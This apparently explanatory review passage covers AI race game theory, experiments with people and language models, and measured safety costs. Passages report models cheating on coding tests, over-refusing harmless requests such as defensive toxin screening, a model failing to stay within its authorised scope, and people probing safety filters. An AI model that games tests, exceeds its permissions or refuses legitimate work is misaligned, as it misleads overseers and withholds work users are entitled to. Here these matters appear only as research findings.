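Safety work that makes AI more useful can also weaken restraint by making winning more valuable. If the value of winning doubles and a disaster is as bad as before, the threshold rises from 10 to about 18 percent. A race with a 15 percent risk then becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the danger has not changed.

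### Whether useful safety work speeds up the race

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed case. People compare a language model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers worked on the method partly to improve alignment, and companies then used it to make products such as ChatGPT.

Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was not very important commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. A commenter objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as a roughly $10 billion investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. According to a reply to the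 same post, ChatGPT had this effect because the public did not yet know how capable language models were. The reply added that people would have found out eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out, so the $10 billion should not count as progress that would not have happened otherwise.

The reply is right that the speedup should be measured against what would have happened anyway. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to accelerate it, so the by-products of their work probably explain little of its progress. But by the same reasoning, if others would soon have developed RLHF to sell products, safety researchers did little for safety by developing it first.

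Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by Carlsmith (2025) in which an actor is safe as long as its *capability frontier* stays within its *safety range*. The frontier is the most capable system the actor has built or deployed, and the safety range is the level of capability it can handle safely. RLHF may extend both. If it extends the safety range by six months of progress but the frontier by eight, the actor is worse off. Faster development also leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability, so some safety research may come too late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* found that faster safety progress favors pacing, but it assumed that the firms' top speed stayed the same.

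### Safety research that rivals can use

When a developer publishes its safety research, its rivals can use it too. The research is then a *public good*, something others benefit from without paying for it, so each developer has a reason to leave the work to someone else.

In the budget example, suppose two developers publish all their safety findings, so that each system improves by 0.6 times the square root of their combined safety spending. If each developer wants the best possible system and does not care how well its rival's performs, they spend 0.09 in total. If they split this equally, each spends 0.045 and reaches a performance of about 1.14, compared with the 1.09 each could reach alone. Spending 0.18 each would be best for both and would raise performance to 1.18. They spend only a quarter of that because each ignores the benefit to the other.

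If each developer wants only to beat the other, the outcome is worse. Published findings improve both systems equally, so the developer that does the research gains no advantage and has less to spend on capability. If neither fears a disaster, both spend nothing on this research. The commercial value of useful safety work therefore gives developers a reason both to do it and to keep it secret.

Tsoy finds a related problem between an AI company and the firms that use its model. When the company does more safety training, the firms do correspondingly less. If the firms would have reached a safety level of 100 on their own, they add 40 when the company's training is worth 60, and only 20 when it is worth 80. The extra training saves the firms money, but their customers are no safer until the company's training is worth more than 100. The company may also do too little training, because it receives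 only part of the benefit through its fees.

In this example, a minimum standard for the company's training would affect the final level of safety only if it were above 100. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that develops a general system and specialists that adapt it later, and finds that weak regulation can even reduce their investment in safety. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's assumptions about costs and bargaining.

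Developers have less reason to hide safety research that has no commercial value, and a shared risk of disaster gives them a reason to publish it. Losing to a rival is less bad if the rival's system becomes safer. Suppose a developer thinks that a safe AI built by its rival would be worth 80 percent as much as one of its own, but that the rival is only half as likely to make its system safe. The right side of the rule for moving money out of safety is then 0.6, and it would fall to 0.2 if shared research made the rival equally safe. To improve its chance of winning by 10 percent, the developer would have accepted a relative loss of safety of up to 6 percent before the research was shared, but no more than 2 percent afterwards.

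This benefit depends on what the rival does with the research. A rival that has held back for fear of a disaster may use the research to build a stronger system, while one that already builds the strongest system it can is more likely to become safer.

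## Experiments with human players, language models and expert role-play

The models so far assume that developers either work out their best response or copy whoever earns more. Researchers cannot rerun a race between companies to check this, but they can have people play a game with similar payoffs, pay them according to the result, and see what they choose. Fernández Domingos and Han did this with an online version of the race from the evolutionary models. They recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked each player to act as a company racing one rival for technological supremacy.

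In every round, both players choose at the same moment between a Safe move, which takes them forward one step, and an Unsafe move, which takes them forward one and a half. They also earn a small sum, which depends on both choices:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end wins a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players split it.

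Unsafe moves bring a risk of a setback, which wipes out everything the player has earned in the race. The risk is the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the player's group. Only players who win or tie face this risk, so a player who loses the race keeps the earnings from each round.

### When the race is a dilemma

As in the evolutionary models, a single round is a Deadlock, but the prize and the setback can change this over a whole race. Two players who always choose Safe expect half the prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 50 + 18 = 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they avoid a setback. If p is the maximum risk, mutual safety pays better when

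68(1 − p) < 59,

which means a maximum risk above about 13 percent. A player who always chooses Unsafe against an always-Safe rival expects 121.6(1 − p), and the rival gets 5.4. The payoffs for the three groups are therefore:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt |

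The race would be a Prisoner's Dilemma if the maximum risk were between 13 and 51 percent, but none of the groups faced a risk in that range. In the 60 percent group, a player who had to choose one kind of move for the whole race should choose Safe only if the rival is more than 68 percent likely to do the same. In the 90 percent group, a likelihood of 3 percent is enough. Safe play should therefore be much more common in the 90 percent group.

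But players can mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which changes their incentives. One Unsafe move is enough to finish half a step ahead of a rival who always plays Safe, and a player who makes only one runs little risk of a setback. A calculation from the game's rules puts the value of this plan at about 102 when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 97 when it is 90 percent, compared with 59 for never playing Unsafe. The incentive to take a small lead is therefore almost the same in both groups. This is consistent with Fernández Domingos and Han's finding that always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can react to each other.

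A player can also do better by losing the race. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays Unsafe. A player who starts with Safe and then switches to Unsafe stays half a step behind, avoids the setback and earns 16.6 on average. A player who matches the rival from the start earns 6.8 on average. Some Unsafe moves in this game are therefore not gambles, because a player who expects to lose can make them without risking a setback. Real companies do not have this protection, since a product that skipped its safety tests can fail even if it comes second.

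### What the players did

Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants in 172 pairs made from the second round on.

Fernández Domingos and Han *pre-registered* their hypotheses, meaning they filed them publicly before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60. They also expected players' taste for risk, which they measured beforehand by having each player pick one of six gambles, to predict how often the player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 56.4 percent at 90, and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict their moves.

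After seeing that people were not playing as the original model predicted, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference between the groups is barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and not significant in regressions that control for players' backgrounds. The groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the group with a 10 percent maximum risk but only 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that a higher private risk makes people more careful.

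The paper's better-known results come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after the data are in. Such patterns are more likely to be coincidences than successful predictions are, so they need a new experiment to confirm them. The fullest regression estimates how each factor changes the log-odds of an Unsafe move:

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by | p-value |
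|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.607 | 1.83 | 0.002 |
| Player is one more step ahead | −0.296 | 0.74 | 0.048 |
| Player's first move was Unsafe | 0.217 | 1.24 | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The top row applies to a player whose own last move was Safe and whose position in the race is average. If such a player has an even chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival plays Safe, that chance rises to about 65 percent after the rival plays Unsafe. This looks like the reciprocity other researchers have found in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, and it fits the conditional habits in the evolutionary models.

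The size of this effect is uncertain, however. In the pre-registered regression, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe moves throughout the race, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls from 0.607 to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of what looks like a response to the last move may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs. That difference could come from how the two players treated each other early on, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could separate them by having people play against a computer that moves at random.

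### Whether falling behind makes players reckless

The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, claims more than its regressions support. The coefficient of −0.296 for race position describes only players in pairs where both had just played Safe. For other players, the regression adds *interaction terms*, which measure how the effect of position changes with the last moves. The main one is 0.466 and applies if the player's own last move was Unsafe. Adding up the terms gives the effect of being one more step ahead in each situation:

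| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Effect of one more step ahead (log-odds) | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.93 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | 1.19 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | 1.23 |

After two Safe moves, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, which matches the paper's title. But players who had just played Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again when they were ahead. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so most decisions did not follow two Safe moves. In a regression without the interactions, the coefficient for position is slightly positive (0.065) and not significant. The negative coefficient for position after two Safe moves is only just significant, and it loses significance (p = 0.113) when the regression leaves out the player's first move.

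Position is also hard to interpret because Unsafe moves put players ahead. People who like to play Unsafe therefore tend to be in front, which would hide any tendency to play more safely when ahead. A better test would give a randomly chosen player a head start. Until someone runs that test, the claim that laggards cut safety rests mainly on theory, such as the desperate laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

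An older experiment had a similar problem with the gap between competitors. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a 1987 model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, in which competitors for a patent must complete several stages and decide how much to invest at each one. In theory, the leader invests more than the follower, and the race becomes more like a monopoly as the gap widens. In the laboratory, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and a wider gap did not bring the race close to monopoly. Players who were level invested more as they neared the end, as predicted. But players in general invested more as they progressed, for reasons Zizzo could not explain, so the theory may explain little of even this result.

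The players in that experiment had no option to reduce safety, so it does not test recklessness. It is relevant to models in which a weaker competitor gives up, such as Naudé and Dimitri's contest, where only the strongest team invests. If people keep investing when a model predicts they will quit, a clear leader may face more competition than the model implies. Company boards have more time and better advice than laboratory subjects, but pride and reputation also give them reasons to continue.

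Both experiments are limited as evidence about AI developers because their players are individuals with small sums at stake, while companies and governments decide through committees, investors and laws. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, every player also faced one rival under the same rules. Without a group that played alone or for a smaller prize, they cannot show that competition caused the Unsafe moves. The setback in their game harms only the player who suffers it, so the experiment does not test the models of shared disaster risk. It does make it less likely that races bring out recklessness only in people who already like to gamble.

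### The same race played by language models

In August 2026, a group including Fernández Domingos and Han published a version of the race with language models as the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares 340 people from the original experiment with seven models, each of which played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. The next table shows how often the people and each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The last column gives the share of a statistical program's predictions that depended on the rival's last move. The program used five facts about the race to predict the next move.

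| Player | Unsafe moves | Weight of rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models, with a weight of 34 percent. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices had little to do with its rival's previous move, so a model can match the human average while following a quite different policy.

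The models also differed in how they responded to risk. GPT-5-nano hardly changed its behavior across the three risk levels. Gemini-3-Flash always played Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 percent and did so 54 percent of the time at 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe on nearly every move at 10 percent and on almost none at 90 percent. Its overall Unsafe rate of one third implies that it mostly played Safe at 60 percent too. Two players maximizing their joint earnings would do nearly the same, since mutual safety pays better once the maximum risk is above 13 percent. Claude's response to risk also explains the misleading weight of 43 percent in the table. Both copies made the same moves, so the rival's last move indicated the risk level to the program.

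People's play was far more varied than Claude Opus 5's. A program that sorted the races into eleven common patterns found all eleven among the human players, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, which compares hundreds of different people with one model playing the same game repeatedly. The seven models together varied more, with Unsafe rates from 17 to 83 percent. An industry that gave such decisions to a single model could behave much more uniformly than one run by people, and a flaw in that model's policy would affect every developer that used it.

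Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played in races with three, four and five competitors.

| Competitors | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe moves | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as competitors joined. This result does not support Polborn's or Armstrong's predictions about the number of developers, but it is not evidence against them either, because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions. The study also ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk.

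In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When its instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). This is probably because a model that often plays Unsafe tends to end up in the lead, which also complicates the human results.

In the models tested this way, changing the described executive from the most cautious type to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured taste for risk was almost uncorrelated with their moves (−0.015). But a description in a prompt works as an instruction, so the right human comparison would be an employee whose boss has told them to take risks. For companies that let AI systems make decisions, the wording of the instructions may matter more than which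 model they use.

The models may not have understood the game. The researchers gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. When the researchers presented the same game to it through different stories, its rate of Unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third. Larger and newer models would probably do better on such a test. Even so, their moves are evidence of how particular models respond to particular prompts, and poor evidence of how people or companies would behave.

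### How language models play the three basic games

The race above mixes several games, depending on the risk and the players' plans. Cobben and colleagues instead test each game separately. Their benchmark, GT-HarmBench, has 1,535 short scenarios that a language model wrote from a list of AI risks. The scenarios include 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, 379 games of Chicken and 317 Stag Hunts. In one scenario, the defense minister of a mid-sized state must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Fifteen models each played both sides.

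The next table shows how often some of these models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. That outcome is mutual restraint in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In Chicken, one side giving way sometimes counts as equally good.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
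| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

The models did best in Chicken, presumably because a crash is the worst outcome for everyone. Their low score in the Stag Hunt is more surprising, since mutual restraint is an equilibrium there. They achieved it only a little more often than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 did even worse in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Payoffs alone don't easily explain this, so these models were probably responding in part to the moral tone of the stories. A weapons treaty that a rival might betray may sound more like a test of ethics than a joint project that might fail.

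Changes in presentation support the same conclusion. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numbers to the stories, the models reached the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. When shown only the numbers, without a story, the models chose the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma 91 percent of the time on average. A language model advising a government might therefore give more aggressive advice when shown a table of payoffs than when given a description of the same crisis.

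The researchers also tested six models with added prompt sentences describing ways to cooperate. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side helped most, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points across all six kinds of game. This increase may reflect obedience more than incentives, because companies train language models to follow instructions and a recommendation is similar to an instruction.

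Messages and contracts made crashes more common in Chicken. Mutual crashes rose from 6 percent of games to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts, because both sides were assured that the other would swerve, and models given this assurance often drove straight. This is the problem with assurance described earlier. A binding contract would have prevented the crashes, but these contracts were only a few sentences in a prompt, which the models could ignore.

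The benchmark can show that an AI system's advice in a race may depend on wording that is irrelevant to the strategic problem. Its scenarios cannot show which game real developers are playing, because each one has its payoffs built in. The models also bear no consequences. The results date quickly, since developers have already replaced most of the models in the table.

### Role-play with people who work on AI

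In a tabletop exercise, players can lie, steal, form alliances and change their plans, which neither a two-choice game nor a short scenario allows. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams of players represent the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. In each turn, every team divides its research effort among AI technologies and takes up to two other actions, which it invents and can keep secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

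Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Players came from think tanks, university courses, student groups, insurance companies and AI companies, and five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about AI risk. In at least 10 sessions, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. These players had relevant knowledge, but few if any would make such decisions for a real state or a leading company.

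Teams stole AI models or research secrets from each other in nearly every session. Company teams told governments that safety was a priority and then often neglected it in private. Companies usually sided with their own government, so the race became one between two national blocs. The bloc that expected to lose often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced system, a danger that Katzke and Futerman derive from the logic of a decisive advantage. But teams also often reached the most advanced technology at the same time, so there was no single winner.

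Teams found it hard to agree to slow down, and even harder to trust the agreements they made. These agreements usually required a government to take control of its companies or form a partnership with them, and deception was common even afterwards. Sessions that ended well nearly always involved cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The three facilitators, who ran the game partly to explore such possibilities, came to believe that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that guarantees each state its independence whoever wins. In the formal models, such a guarantee lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, because it makes losing less terrible.

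These patterns should not be read as forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not count how often each one occurred. The facilitators wrote down what they remembered as important and sorted their notes into groups, and they had filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also designed the game, regularly compared notes, and made many of the decisions that determined how each session went, such as whether an advanced system turned out to be safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this can push the story in particular directions.

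Even with better records, the sessions could not be used to estimate the probability of a war over AI. If 30 of the 43 sessions had ended in a military attack, a standard calculation would put the rate at 70 percent, give or take 14 percentage points, but that rate would apply only to future sessions with the same rules, facilitators and kind of players. The rules already put the teams in something like a race and give each its own conditions for victory, so the sessions cannot show whether real states would choose to race. Players also know that nobody will die if they order an attack and that the session will be over by the evening, which may make some players bolder than any government. Others may be more cautious than a government because they came to learn about the dangers of AI.

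Role-play is more useful for finding moves that simpler games leave out, such as theft. If a laggard can steal the leader's system, the leader gains less by racing ahead, and an agreement to pause needs to cover security as well as research. Even without knowing how often theft would happen, researchers can then use a formal model to examine how much it matters, and governments can check whether their plans allow for it.

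## Measured effects of safety work on usefulness

In these experiments, the researchers set how much players had to give up for safety. For real AI systems, researchers can measure this loss by comparing a model with and without a particular kind of safety work. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a way to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score does not drop.

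That definition leaves out much of what customers care about. Safety work can lower a model's score on a reasoning test while its users remain satisfied, or leave the score unchanged but make the model refuse a chemist's ordinary questions.

### Training to follow instructions

The clearest case of safety work improving a product is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, the human-feedback method discussed earlier. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), paid raters compared the two models' answers to requests like those of OpenAI's customers. They preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time (±3 points), and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was also given examples of good answers. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even when the InstructGPT model was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

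Some of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 was in safety. When an answer was supposed to draw only on text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced toxic text about 25 percent less often when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

The training made the model worse at some other tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. The raters liked the resulting model just as much. They also cared little about skill at academic tasks. Against a common baseline, InstructGPT won 73 percent of comparisons, while two versions of GPT-3 trained on collections of academic tasks won 27 and 30 percent.

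The raters were not paying customers. GPT-3 also had no training in following instructions, so there was a lot to gain. Today's models already have such training, and more of it probably helps less. It can also do harm that users do not notice at once. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after developers turned them into chatbots. The chatbots' calibration error, the gap between how confident they were in their answers and how often they were right, was 11.5 percent higher on average.

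### Training to refuse harmful requests

Safety training has reduced performance more in reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training for reasoning had made models less safe, and that safety training then made them worse at reasoning. Training on a dataset called DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning accuracy of two models, DeepSeek-32B and LIMO, by about 15 percentage points each. Training on a second dataset, SafeChain, lowered accuracy less but also restored less safety.

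*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and reports that the known remedies still leave a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, argues that the evidence does not justify assuming a loss is unavoidable, because studies have measured different things under different training methods.

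The later survey has the better case, since the size of the loss depends heavily on the method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss to training examples, written by people or other models, that do not resemble what the model itself would write. Models with a larger mismatch also lost more. Compared with ordinary safety training, rewriting the examples to fit the model raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent with the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2 percent with another. But ordinary safety training had already damaged the model used for comparison, so these gains do not show that the tax has gone.

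Developers can also start safety work earlier, during pretraining, when a model first learns language. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining data and reports only a "marginal effect" on general capabilities. It counts the difficulty of adding a technique to existing training as part of the safety tax. This makes sense in a race, because a method that doesn't reduce accuracy can still take weeks of engineers' time.

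### Filters and wrongly refused requests

A developer can also leave the model as it is and add a filter that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, built to stop people from extracting instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, added 23 percent to the computing required and refused 0.38 percent of real users' requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to improve on them. The next table compares the paper's version of the older design with three newer ones. The third column comes from tests in which people tried to get past the filters.

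| Filter | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Reads replies together with requests | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheap first check | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| First check reads the model's internal activity | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The second design roughly halved the rate of serious weaknesses but needed 50 percent more computation, which is the kind of trade-off built into most race models. The last design is safer than the older one and needs far less computation. If the older design still increased computation by 23 percent, the last would increase it by about 0.8 percent. The last design refused one request in 2,000, and some of those were presumably dangerous, so it blocked an even smaller share of harmless requests.

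These are a developer's measurements of its own product, and they cover only a few kinds of weapon. They are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about dangerous chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the filter wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test but 26 percent of those from GPQA, a much harder test written for experts. Larger filters made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, so a developer can avoid some of them by using more computing power.

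Even without a separate filter, models also refuse requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three of Anthropic's models refused when asked to screen biological sequences for hazards.

| Model | Refused when the sequence was a toxin | Refused when it was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Sonnet 5 at telling toxin sequences from the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused, but it was useless as a safeguard because it approved every toxin. Screening sequences is defensive work, so even refusing to assess a toxin fails the laboratory, which still doesn't learn whether the sequence is dangerous. A laboratory doing this work would notice such refusals, although they almost never affect the general public.

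### Reliability

Customers want an AI agent to report its results honestly and to act only where it has permission. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model for such qualities in some situations also improves its behavior in others. They replaced 5 percent of the data in a training run with conversations that rewarded the model for honesty, caution and openness to correction, then compared it with a model trained with the same computing power on ordinary data alone.

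The model with the added data did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The tests cover alignment, safety and health, not general capability, so they do not show whether losing 5 percent of its ordinary training weakened the model's other skills.

Users would notice some of the gains. The model did better on nine of ten health and mental-health tests, mainly by making fewer factual errors and giving more appropriate advice. In another run, the model also cheated less on programming tasks that it could not honestly complete, even though the added conversations were all about health. Its score for avoiding such cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A company that buys software from an AI agent wants code that works, rather than code that only appears to pass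 its tests.

The training data probably helped. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose situations in which a blanket refusal would be a poor answer, so the model had to learn to be both careful and useful.

None of these results includes sales figures, so the commercial value of reliability is mostly an inference. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Unreliability can therefore keep an agent from being released, but this case does not show how much more customers would pay for a reliable one.

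### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety problems may shrink without any safety work because models become more capable. Ren and colleagues tested this in 2024 by combining 12 capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then measuring how closely results on each safety test correlated with that score. A correlation of 1 would mean that more capable models always did better on the safety test, and −1 that they always did worse.

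| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral rules (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups of people equally (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting tricks written by people to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Avoiding unethical acts in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.53 |
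| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with models' capability. Ren and colleagues warn that companies can use such tests for "safetywashing", or presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They advise researchers to focus on problems that remain or get worse as models improve.

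These results also suggest that a race would neglect the kinds of safety that don't improve with capability. A developer that cares only about winning would still build models that know moral rules and avoid common misconceptions. But those models would also know more about weapons, and making them more capable would not correct that.

A correlation between capability and safety scores across models doesn't show how safety work affects any one model. The developers of the strongest models may also have done the most safety training, which would make some safety scores seem to rise with capability alone. A test whose scores correlate closely with capability can still measure something that matters, such as whether a model repeats falsehoods.

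Jagadeesh and colleagues later looked at OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. A model's score on one alignment test only weakly predicted its score on another, with an average correlation of about 0.11. Newer models scored better overall on honesty, caution and similar traits, but openness to correction remained a relative weakness. This study was not a repeat of the 2024 one, and it cannot separate the effect of greater capability from that of better safety training.

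### Safety research by AI systems

Safety work also takes researchers' time, but AI systems can now do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, made-up facts and a tendency to agree with users' mistakes. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested each one in about half an hour on a single graphics processor. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen.

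An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a human researcher cost $150. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. People with experience in safety research proposed fixes for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them.

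The fixes preserved some abilities better than others. Scores on a general knowledge test held steady or rose with eight of the ten fixes, and scores on school mathematics did so with seven, though one fix lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell with all ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way. Customers would probably notice the decline, because InstructGPT became popular for following instructions.

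Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that clearly damaged a capability, but with only 200 to 300 questions per test, their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Catching a drop of 3 points would take roughly 16 times as many questions. Measuring the safety tax accurately takes extra work that a developer in a hurry may not want to do.

In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week trying to correct ten kinds of bad behavior at once in GLM-4-32B, a mid-sized open model. On a scale where 100 means every problem is gone, the best version that passed all the checks scored 22. Another version scored 48 but refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 failed the one for refusing harmless requests, as did 84 of the 90 failed versions of a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. Making a model refuse more was the easiest way for the agents to make it look safer,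 and without this check they would have delivered safer but less useful models. A better method may exist, since the score reached after a week is not a proven limit.

The savings in researchers' time also have to be weighed against the hardware used. Each of the 12 agents had eight graphics processors, so the experiment used 96 processors for a week.

### Testing and interpretability

Testing a model does not change it, so customers notice only if the results lead to changes or the testing delays the release. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the last of Anthropic's filters. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $260,000, a small sum for a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars.

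The larger drawback of safety work is the time it takes. If a developer is three months ahead of its rival, six weeks of testing uses up half its lead. Some tests avoid this delay because they can run while the product is in use. For example, Anthropic ran a new filter in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to measure how often the filter would refuse requests. This method works for a filter, but it can't show whether a new model is safe to release.

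Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, also leaves the product unchanged until someone turns a finding into a tool. One such tool is the first check in Anthropic's filter, a *probe* that applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) needs about 377,000 calculations for each word or part of a word. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. These figures leave out the years of research behind such methods, and most interpretability research has not yet produced a comparable tool.

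### Which safety work pays for itself

The next table sorts the kinds of safety work by their effect on what users get.

| Safety work | Effect on usefulness | Evidence |
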